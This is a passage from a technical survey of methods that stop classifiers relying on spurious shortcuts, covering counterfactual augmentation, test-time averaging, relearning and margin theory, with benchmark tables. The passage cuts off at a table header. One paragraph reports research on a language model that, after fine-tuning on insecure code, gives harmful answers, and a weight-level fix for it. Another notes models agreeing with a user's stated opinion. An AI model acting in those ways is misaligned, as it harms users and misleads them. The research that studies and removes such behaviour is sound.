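In film reviews, the patterns were mostly sentiment words. Removing them barely changed BERT's predictions, because the edited reviews expressed the same opinion in other words. The test correctly found no shortcuts. Its main assumption is that the rewriting changes nothing else that matters. In a manual check of 100 edited sentence pairs, 94 kept their original label.

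The programs can then supply the missing group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these labels to retrain the last layer of a toxicity classifier, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published result of 70.1% with hand-made labels. A different correction method wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about minorities when it used the programs' groups instead of groups based on simple word counts, but it missed more toxic ones. The approach also misses shortcuts that a short program cannot detect, such as topic or style.

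Automatically found labels are often less reliable than true ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which finds groups by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced a network's predictions. Correction methods usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the shortcut in a model's weights. Their main example is a language model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a shortcut, because every training example combines the coding task with the persona of a malicious author. They fine-tune the model once and find the direction that accounts for most of the change in each weight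 matrix. They then restart fine-tuning from the original model and block changes in those directions.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the main direction is close to the persona's if the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, the task consists of many different parts, and the persona's push is much stronger than the task's. If the push is ten times as strong and the task has 25 equally strong components, the directions match to within about 4%, given enough data. In the coding experiment, the method removed all of the measured misalignment and kept 98% of coding performance. In a second experiment, on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. If the task has the stronger push, the method may block the task instead, so the researchers suggest inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them.

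## Can a trained classifier be corrected at test time?

Most of the methods so far change a classifier's training. A hospital that buys a finished model, or a person who uses a language model over the internet, usually has neither the training data nor the means to retrain, but can still change the input. How much the prediction changes when they swap the shortcut in an input shows how much the model relies on it, and averaging the predictions over the swaps can remove the dependence. Researchers first used such edits during training.

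### Adding edited copies to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of each training example that show what the input would have been with other shortcut values. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, minimise

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_s ℓ(f(xᵢ(s)), yᵢ),

where N is the number of examples, K the number of shortcut values and xᵢ(s) the copy of example i with value s. Every label now appears equally often with every shortcut value. If the edits are exact, training therefore has the same target as reweighting to equally common shortcut values, but no example needs a large weight. In the small example, reweighting reduced the effective sample size to 36% of the data, and exact edits avoid that loss.

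Exact edits are hard to make. Feder and colleagues wanted to diagnose patients from clinical notes without relying on a shortcut, the writing style of the doctor or nurse. If one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a program that rewrites other patients' notes in that doctor's style might invent readings for them. To prevent this, the method compares patients with similar medication and laboratory results. It assumes that, among such patients, who writes the note is unrelated to what each possible author would have written.

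For each patient, the method finds a similar patient whose earlier note had the same author but whose discharge summary was written by someone else. Using numerical representations of the text, it measures how the second patient's text changed between the earlier note and the summary, then adds that change to the first patient's earlier note. This assumes that a change of author has the same effect on similar patients' notes. On notes from a different hospital dataset, precision was more than seven percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and recall was more than eight points higher. Reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and group DRO all produced smaller gains.

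In a second experiment, the classifier predicted restaurant ratings from reviews, and the shortcut was whether a review mentioned food. After the correlation between the shortcut and the rating changed, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with edited copies. Copies that a language model wrote without causal guidance lowered accuracy to 62%, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. In simulations where the correlation was strong, edits still beat the alternatives even when they moved the shortcut only about a fifth of the way to its new value.

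Language models can also make edits that look right but leave the shortcut in place. Ravuru and Srivastava tell their editing model that replacing a suspicious phrase with a near-synonym does not count as removing it.

Another approach keeps the shortcut and changes the content. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies this to pairs of sentences. A language model rewrites the first sentence so that the correct label changes, while the second sentence keeps its telltale phrase. The phrase then appears with conflicting labels. However, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* that models trained on such pairs can learn to use only the edited content and ignore the rest.

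In *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023) shift a network's internal features, rather than its input, towards those of other classes. They derive a loss that approximates training on infinitely many shifted copies. Logit adjustment for rare classes is a special case of that loss.

*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) plants a controllable artificial shortcut. While training a classifier on photographs of faces, Zhang and colleagues append a row of zeros to the network's features for one sex and a row of ones for the other. At test time, they append a row of 0.5s for everyone instead. For recognising blond hair, this raised accuracy from 78.8% to 91.5% and lowered the measured gender bias from 40.8% to 10.1%. For predicting whether a face was labelled attractive, the bias fell only from 26.2% to 24.1%, because the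 network had hardly used the planted feature. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a training step that makes the network rely on it.

### Averaging predictions over edits

Matton and colleagues leave the model unchanged and edit only the inputs it receives in use, a method they call counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA). An editor, usually another language model, produces one version of the input for each shortcut value. The corrected prediction is the weighted average

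Σ_s w_s(x) · m(x_s),

where x_s is the version with shortcut value s, m is the model's predicted probability that Y=1, and the weights w_s sum to 1. The versions are the same whichever value the original had, so the average does not depend on S as long as the weights don't. A familiar special case gives a model a multiple-choice question with the options in several orders and averages the answers.

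The best weights are P(s | C), the frequency of each shortcut value among training examples with the same content. In the small example, 70% of cases with C=1 have S=1.

| Content | Prediction with S=1 | Prediction with S=0 | Average with best weights | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C=1 | 96.4% | 25% | 75% | 60.7% |
| C=0 | 75% | 3.6% | 25% | 39.3% |

The best weights recover the predictor that uses C alone. Equal weights rank the patients in the same order but give probabilities that are too close to 50%.

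Averaging the predictions for a text's edited versions with any fixed weights gives the same AUC as the best invariant predictor, although the probabilities are generally wrong. As in the section on logit adjustment, the model's log-odds for a text edited to have shortcut value s are those of the best invariant predictor plus λ(s) = ln [ P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0) ], which is the same for every text. If one text's content is stronger evidence for Y=1 than another's, each of its edited versions therefore gets a higher prediction than the corresponding version of the other text, and so its average is also higher.

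Someone who knew λ(s) could subtract it, but the edits only reveal differences between its values. In the small example, λ is ln 9 for S=1 and −ln 9 for S=0, a difference of ln 81. A shortcut present in 50% of sick patients and 1.2% of healthy ones would produce the same difference. If the predictions for the two versions of a case are 96.4% and 25%, the chance of disease from the content alone is 75% in the small example but 40% with this other shortcut. Finding the correct probability therefore requires some information about the training data.

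### Taking the weights from the language model

A language model trained on complete texts may contain that information, because it also assigns a probability to the text itself. Matton and colleagues weight each edited version by its probability, divided by the total probability of all versions. If the content suggests Y=1, a version whose shortcut usually accompanies Y=1 should be more probable and so get more weight.

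These weights are the best ones only if the model's probability for each text matches the text's frequency in the training distribution, and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut value. An edit that makes one version longer or clumsier violates the second condition. The underlying theory also assumes that the data are anti-causal with a purely spurious link, that the model's predictions match the training distribution, and that the editor leaves the content unchanged.

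Select-CTTA is a procedure for deciding whether to trust the estimated weights. It runs three checks on a batch of unlabelled test inputs and uses equal weights if any of them fails:

- Strength. Changing the shortcut must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Below that, all choices of weights give similar predictions, so there is little to gain from estimating them.
- Collapse. The median weight on any one shortcut value must not exceed 0.8. A higher value can mean that the editor makes one kind of version sound more natural.
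- Alignment. Texts whose content points more strongly to Y=1 must tend to put more weight on the shortcut value associated with Y=1. The rank correlation has to be at least 0.5.

Matton and colleagues fixed these thresholds before running the experiments. The checks can still reject correct weights. In the earlier variant of the small example where only 10% of patients have the disease, the best weights put 87% on S=0 for most patients, so they fail the collapse check. Equal weights then give a patient with C=1 a 39% chance of disease instead of the correct 25%, but the ranking of patients is still correct.

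### Maths solutions and biographies

The experiments used six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the other, it distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the shortcut was gender. In the training data, 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones came with the opinion that they were incorrect, and 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. The test data reversed these rates.

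Matton and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways, on all the tokens (words and word pieces) or on the label only. The table shows the six models' average AUC in the reversed test.

| Method | Maths, all tokens | Occupation, all tokens | Maths, label only | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
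| Weights from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

For models trained on all tokens, Select-CTTA raised the AUC from 0.062 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.271 to 0.930 on occupation. Training on the label alone does not reward a model for learning how often each shortcut value accompanies each kind of text. For models trained that way, their own weights did worse than equal weights, and Select-CTTA chose equal weights.

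On maths, Select-CTTA beat balanced training on all tokens, which reached 0.688. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights act as a second prediction of the label, with different errors from the classifier's. This would also explain why the model's weights gave a higher AUC than equal weights, which in theory already rank the cases as well as possible. But 0.688 is a weak baseline, since balanced training on the label alone reached 0.791. Accuracy on maths also rose to only 59.7%, from 5.9%.

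The occupation test favours the method somewhat. It included only paralegals whose biographies the editor could rewrite for either gender. Only 48 of them were men, so at least 228 of the 276 male paralegal biographies in the reversed test were women's biographies that the editor had already changed to men's.

Select-CTTA also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. Their AUC on maths was 0.113, which suggests that they already tended to agree with the user. Select-CTTA raised it to 0.609. On occupation, where the models relied less on the shortcut, their AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.792.

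When the test data kept the training correlation, the correction lowered the AUC of the models trained on all tokens from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupation.

### Using the shortcut where it still works

The user can avoid that loss if they can find out how reliable the shortcut is in the new setting, and unlabelled data can be enough for this. In the small example, C agrees with Y 75% of the time. If S agrees with Y at a rate q, then C and S agree at a rate of 0.25 + 0.5q, which is 70% when q is 90% and 72.5% when q is 95%. A hospital can therefore calculate q from how often C and S agree, without knowing any diagnoses.

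Sun and colleagues use this idea for shortcuts labelled in the training data. After dividing by the training frequencies, as in logit adjustment, they multiply by the new ones:

P_new(y, s | x) ∝ [P_train(y, s | x) / P_train(y, s)] · P_new(y, s).

They estimate P_new(y, s) with the expectation maximisation algorithm. It starts from the training frequencies and uses the formula to calculate each new input's probability of belonging to each group. It then averages each group's probabilities across the new inputs to get that group's new frequency, and repeats the two steps until the frequencies settle.

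On coloured digits and chest X-rays, the adapted classifier matched the invariant one when label and shortcut were independent, and beat it when the two were correlated in either direction. On Waterbirds, where the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set, the adapted classifier's average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training. On a collection of online comments, it was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The largest group in that collection was even more common in the test set than in the training set, which favours ordinary training.

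### Relearning the shortcut without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) introduces stable feature boosting (SFB), which needs training environments instead of shortcut labels. During training, SFB uses a penalty such as IRM's to separate features whose relationship to the label is stable (C in the small example) from those whose relationship varies (S). In the new setting, it keeps the stable predictor and uses its predictions as labels to relearn how S relates to Y.

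Suppose S agrees with Y 95% of the time at a new hospital. For each patient with C=1, SFB draws a provisional label Ŷ that is 1 with probability 75%. For each patient with C=0, the probability is 25%. These labels are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but the stable predictor's own probabilities are enough to calculate that figure. Among patients with S=1, 61.25% get the label 1. SFB corrects this with

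P(Y=1 | S) = [P(Ŷ=1 | S) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels for healthy and sick patients. Here the result is (0.6125 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 95%, the true value, even though the labels used to find it were wrong more than a third of the time. (In practice, SFB uses the probabilities themselves as labels, which gives the same averages with less noise.)

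SFB then adds the log-odds (written "logit") from both features:

logit P(Y=1 | C, S) = logit P(Y=1 | C) + logit P(Y=1 | S) − logit P(Y=1),

The last term avoids counting the frequency of the disease twice. A patient with C=1 and S=1 has odds of 3 × 19 = 57, or a 98.3% chance of disease. The table lists accuracy, then average logarithmic loss, for this predictor and the earlier ones.

| How often S agrees with Y | ERM | C alone | C and relearned S |
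|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95%, 0.19 | 75%, 0.56 | 95%, 0.17 |
| 50% | 50%, 0.99 | 75%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.56 |
| 10% | 10%, 1.70 | 75%, 0.56 | 90%, 0.28 |

At 95%, relearning gains 20 percentage points over C alone but hardly improves on ERM, because ERM already follows S. Its advantage over ERM appears when the shortcut weakens or reverses.

These figures assume unlimited unlabelled data. With 100 patients for whom S=1, the standard error of the 95% estimate is about nine percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about three. An estimate above 100% has to be capped, and the classifier then treats S as always correct. A weaker stable predictor needs more data. If C were right only 55% of the time, the standard error with 1,000 patients would be about 16 points.

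### What relearning requires

The stable features must have the same relationship to the label in the new setting, and the stable predictor's probabilities must be accurate. If the new hospital has a different disease rate, as in the earlier example of label shift, that relationship changes, and the provisional labels and their correction will be wrong. The method of Sun and colleagues can handle this change because it also re-estimates the label frequencies. The stable features must also give some information about the label, because otherwise the denominator in the correction would be zero.

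The last condition is that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. To see why it is needed, suppose C and S are two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one setting, Y=1 only when both are 1. In another, Y=1 only when C is 1 and S is 0. The unlabelled data are identical in both settings, and C=1 always means a 50% chance that Y=1, but S=1 makes Y=1 more likely in the first setting and rules it out in the second. No method that has only the stable predictor and unlabelled data can tell the two settings apart.

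On simulated data nearly identical to the small example, with the shortcut right in 10% of test cases, ERM was 9.9% accurate, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%. On coloured digits, ERM was 27.9% accurate, IRM 69.7% and SFB 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. When colour matched the label in 90% of test images, SFB scored 90.5% and IRM 70.3%. When colour carried no information, SFB was slightly worse than IRM, at 69.2% against 69.9%.

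In a single round of relearning on the digits, correcting for wrong labels raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.4%. Calibrating the stable predictor raised it further to 84.9%, and most of the remaining gain came from repeating the process with the improved predictions. Starting from the stable predictor's guesses also mattered. When an ERM network was retrained on its own predictions with the colours fully reversed, its accuracy fell from 7.6% to 0.0% because those labels reproduced the shortcut.

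The gains were smaller on real images. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with each style in turn as the new setting, SFB beat ERM by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. On tissue images from different hospitals, ERM, IRM and SFB performed about equally. IRM did not beat ERM there, which suggests that discarding unstable features brought no benefit. SFB worked in one simulation that violated the independence condition, reaching 88.6%, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

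Adaptation that raises average accuracy can lower accuracy for the smallest groups. At the hospital where S is right 95% of the time, the adapted classifier follows S whenever S and C conflict, so it misdiagnoses the other 5% of patients. Sun and colleagues skip the adaptation step when the goal is worst-group accuracy, and they note that some standards of equal treatment forbid relying on a feature such as sex even when it improves predictions.

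## Why can a network keep the shortcut when its objective is right?

The derivations for reweighting, logit adjustment and the penalties describe the best predictor for each objective, given unlimited data. A real network is trained on finite data by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's coefficients in the direction that lowers the training loss. A large network can get this loss close to zero in many ways. On Waterbirds, it could classify every bird by its shape, or rely on the background and memorise the few birds for which that fails. The objective has nearly the same value for both solutions, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

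### A shortcut that fades too slowly

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where the content alone is enough to predict every label. They found two reasons training can still produce a classifier that uses the shortcut.

The first, statistical skew, comes from the number of examples in each group. Suppose that in the small example C now always agrees with Y, while S still agrees 90% of the time. C, S and Y are each +1 or −1, and the classifier's score is cC + sS. An example's margin is its score multiplied by Y, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Both c and s start at zero, so every example initially has the same loss. The first training step therefore changes each coefficient in proportion to its feature's correlation with the label, which is 1 for C and 0.8 for S.

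Later steps undo this slowly. With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which is close to the logarithmic loss when margins are large, s settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, while c keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. S has 17% as much influence on the score as C after 1,000 units of time (steps multiplied by step size), and still has 8% after a million. If the groups were equally large, or weighted to count equally, s would stay at zero.

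To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every contradicting one. Networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the added feature than networks trained without them, even though the duplicates contained nothing new to fit.

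### Memorising the exceptions

The second reason, geometric skew, remains even after unlimited training. If a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Among the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

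In the example above, the maximum-margin classifier uses only C. Real images also contain noise, which a classifier can use to memorise them. Suppose each of 1,000 training images has a mark that appears in no other image. Let C have strength 1, S strength 10 and each mark strength 30. The table shows how much each feature adds to the margin under the maximum-margin classifier.

| Image | From C | From S | From its own mark | Margin |
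|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, S agrees with Y (900 images) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Training, S disagrees with Y (100 images) | 0.29 | −0.56 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| New, S agrees with Y | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.85 |
| New, S disagrees with Y | 0.29 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.27 |

This classifier labels every training image correctly but misclassifies every new image in the minority groups. Its squared coefficients sum to 0.29, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only C. The sum is lower because using S to classify the majority adds little to it, and only 100 exceptions are left to memorise.

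Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real images, where fitting more examples required larger coefficients. Let r be the size of the coefficients needed to fit the minority groups without S, divided by the size needed to fit all the data without S. They prove that when S is coded as ±1, the maximum-margin classifier gives it a coefficient of at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, the coefficient is at least 0.6. Flipping S then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error.

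### Why example weights can stop mattering

Giving each minority image in the table a weight of 9 would not change the limiting classifier, because the definition of the maximum-margin classifier does not involve weights. For an example with a large margin m and weight u, the loss is about

u · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln u)).

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 9, or 2.2. This shift matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Discarding examples does change the limit. With 100 training images of each kind, the maximum-margin classifier gives S a coefficient of zero.

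Training often stops long before this limit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that linear classifiers trained on the features of standard networks approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. Weights also keep their effect if regularisation keeps the margins small, or if the classifier cannot fit every example.

In that last case the usual weights may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that equalises the error rates of a common and a rare class, for normally distributed features and squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features per training example. The weight is

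(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ).

If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and data is unlimited, δ is zero and the weight that equalises the error rates is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With one feature for every five examples, the weight rises to 7. With two or more features for every five examples, no weight equalises the error rates.

### Adding to the logits or multiplying them

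Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compared weights with two other corrections by putting all three into one loss, which they call the vector-scaling loss. For an example with margin m it is

ω · ln(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δm)).

Here ω is a weight, ι is an additive term like the one in logit adjustment, and Δ multiplies the logit. Each can differ between classes or groups. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to ω · e^(ι − Δm), so ι acts like a weight and loses its effect in the same way. Δ keeps its effect because that effect grows with the margin. For linear classifiers that can fit every training example, Kini and colleagues prove that ω and ι do not affect the limiting classifier, while the ratio of the multipliers sets the ratio of the margins. Halving Δ for a rare class doubles its margin relative to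 the common class.

In the table's example, the classifier stops using S entirely if the minority images must have margins 3.7 times as large as those of the majority images. Fitting the data with C is then easier than using S and memorising the exceptions.

Early in training, however, the same multiplier is harmful. When all scores are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to ωΔ, so a small Δ makes the minority count for less. A larger ι for the minority partly compensates, which is why the loss includes both terms. In a test on CIFAR-10 where half of the classes had only 1% as many images as the others, balanced accuracy was 78.2% with the additive term, 73.3% with the multiplier and 79.1% with both. Kini and colleagues think the multiplier did worse because training had not yet reached the late phase where it helps. On Waterbirds, after 300 passes through the data, the multiplier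 had the advantage. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% for ordinary training, 70.1% with the additive term, 75.4% with the multiplier and 76.7% with both. (The additive terms in this experiment were powers of the group sizes instead of the usual logarithms, so it does not directly test logit adjustment.)

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that their additive correction reduces geometric skew by enlarging the minority groups' margins, but both can be right at different stages of training. In the small example, the correction shifts the margins by about 2.2. If they would otherwise be about 5, they become 7.2 in the minority groups and 2.8 in the majority groups, a large difference. If they would otherwise be about 100, they become 102.2 and 97.8, and the boundary hardly moves. The claim therefore holds when training stops early, when regularisation limits the margins or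 when the classifier cannot fit all the data, but not for a linear classifier that fits all the data and trains without limit.

Liu and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group-balanced accuracy was 20.8% with ordinary training, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with the additive correction. Either training stopped well before the limit or the classifier could not fit every image, since otherwise all three methods would have produced the same classifier.

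### Is the loss function to blame?

Geometric skew can occur even with fewer features than examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 features on 1,000 examples. One feature always matched the label, a second (the shortcut) was ten times as strong but matched it only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy with the shortcut reversed stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. They prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is strong enough, few enough examples contradict it, and there are enough noise features to memorise those examples.

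They blame the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, because it always falls as margins grow and tolerates very unequal margins. A classifier that uses only a perfect content feature of constant strength has the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large. One of them adds a penalty on the squared score,

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λ · f(x)².

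This penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.5% to 70.3% on photographs of celebrities, without group labels for training or for choosing settings. These figures are averages over only two runs. Ordinary training with a high learning rate and strong weight decay (a penalty on large coefficients) may work in a similar way. Varying these two settings changed its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 percentage points.

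The theorem behind equal margins requires fewer features than examples. The table above has more features than examples, and every training image already has a margin of exactly 1 even though the classifier relies on S. The experiments also used large networks, so the theorem does not explain why the penalty helped. Equal margins are also the wrong goal when the content is ambiguous, as in the original small example, where C is right only 75% of the time.

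### Penalties that memorised data satisfy

Memorisation can also defeat methods that compare environments or groups. If every training example has margin m, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

−m / (1 + e^m).

Scaling up the classifier in the table until every training margin is 20 shrinks the derivative to about −0.00000004 in every environment, however often S predicts the label correctly there. Even multiplied by a λ of 100,000, the square of this derivative adds less than a billionth to the objective. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to make training remove S.

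On new images from a hospital where S is right 90% of the time, the same derivative would be about 0.5, because the classifier is confidently wrong about the other 10%. Estimating the penalty on held-out data would reveal the problem. The same reasoning applies to REx, since all the training losses are equal, and to the conditional independence penalty, since the training scores depend only on Y. Group DRO also has little left to correct once the loss is close to zero in every group.

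### Why networks learn the shortcut first

Linear models learn a strong feature, such as S in the table, faster at first because it has larger gradients. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a feature's simplicity can have the same effect. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different (the XOR function), so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The network has one hidden layer and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

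At first the network's output is close to zero, and its coefficients change mainly in response to correlations between single inputs and the label. Only the shortcut has such a correlation. A neuron must combine two inputs to learn the content, so the shortcut starts with an advantage of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The coefficients for both then grow exponentially. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples large margins, those examples' gradients shrink, and the coefficients for the content almost stop growing.

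After enough training to learn the content if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share is fixed and large enough, simulations show the network learning the content later. Some neurons specialise in the content and others keep the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, the content's growth rate at this stage is

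2λ(1 − λ) · ln[(1 − λ)/λ],

where λ is now the minority share. The rate is 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%, so a rarer minority delays the content more than fourfold.

### The content is often already in the network

If a network has learned both features, changing how it combines them may be enough to reduce its reliance on the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs.

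They also tested ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on normal test images but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have taught them the shapes of birds.

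Further experiments used images with a simple handwritten digit in the top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in the bottom half as the content. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the content when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the content in all three cases. As in the XOR model, a network may fail to learn difficult content if exceptions to the shortcut are too rare.

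The benefit of retraining the last layer also depends on the data used. Hill and colleagues found that retraining produced large gains when the held-out data was more balanced across groups than the training data, but did not improve on ordinary training when the group proportions were the same. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retraining on balanced groups could improve worst-group accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

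## How do the methods compare in experiments?

Most results so far come from the people who proposed each method, and they used different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. A gain of five percentage points over ERM means little if the new method was tuned with a hundred trial runs and ERM with one. In a fair comparison, every method has the same architecture and the same number of tuning runs, and researchers report where they used shortcut labels. A method trained without these labels still depends on them if researchers use them to choose among trained models, as Liu and colleagues did with logit correction.

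In stricter comparisons, IRM did not consistently beat well-tuned ERM on two benchmarks, DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) and WILDS (Koh and colleagues, 2021). *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) showed that equalising the groups by discarding or reweighting examples did about as well as more elaborate methods. Two of IRM's inventors, Arjovsky and Lopez-Paz, co-wrote that paper.

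### Choosing the model is part of the method

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset and reran the best one three times. They also measured how much worst-group accuracy drops when the decision to stop training is made without shortcut labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 percentage points on average over six datasets, and by 30.9 on the CheXpert X-rays. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels, lowered it by 1.8.

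That criterion would not help in the small example. ERM is 90% accurate on both classes, and the predictor that uses C alone is 75% accurate on both, so the criterion would select ERM. It probably works on real datasets because the groups on which a classifier has low accuracy often belong to a class on which it has low accuracy overall.

Even with shortcut labels, it is hard to choose models and settings reliably if the validation data contain few exceptions to the shortcut. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this situation, using little data and a very strong correlation that persisted in the validation set, and found that these choices became unreliable. With ten validation examples in the smallest group, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences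 between methods.

The study compared five ways of correcting the same biased image classifiers. Four of them, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, need group labels. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, improved performance on new data most consistently. It adds edited training images, which an explanation method generates by looking for small changes that would flip the classifier's decision. The three methods based on explanations generally beat group DRO and last-layer retraining. The comparison did not include IRM or logit adjustment.

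### Balancing the data is hard to beat

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* compares the methods on text from two sources, where the source is the shortcut. In the training data, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label, and these rates were reversed in the test data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* again tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset and used shortcut labels to choose among them. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal for three tasks: finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting death in hospital and detecting hate speech.

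| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Discarding examples to balance the groups | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Repeating examples to balance the groups | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% |

Balancing the groups did best on average. Most of these figures varied by two to six points between runs, so the differences on drug abuse are too small to interpret.

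IRM was unlikely to work in this design because its environments were the two sources, and the source was the shortcut. The sources also had different label frequencies, which made the relation between content and label look unstable, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates. A predictor that uses both content and source satisfies IRM's constraint because it can give the right probability in each source. The constraint therefore favors keeping the shortcut. IRM did much better in the tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, where the environments had equal label frequencies.

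Balancing also did well on medical images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained classifiers on data where the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The shortcut was line thickness in separating low digits from high ones, the patient's sex in detecting pleural effusion on chest X-rays, and an artificial image filter in detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans. They tested each classifier on the original test set, a balanced one and one with the correlation reversed.

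Most of the methods divide a network's representation into two parts, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the shortcut, and penalise dependence between the parts. The penalties include distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent, and an estimate of mutual information. The adversarial method uses a single shared representation. It trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut from that representation, and trains the network to make this prediction fail. The table shows the AUC.

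| Method | Effusion, original | Effusion, reversed | Digits, reversed | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
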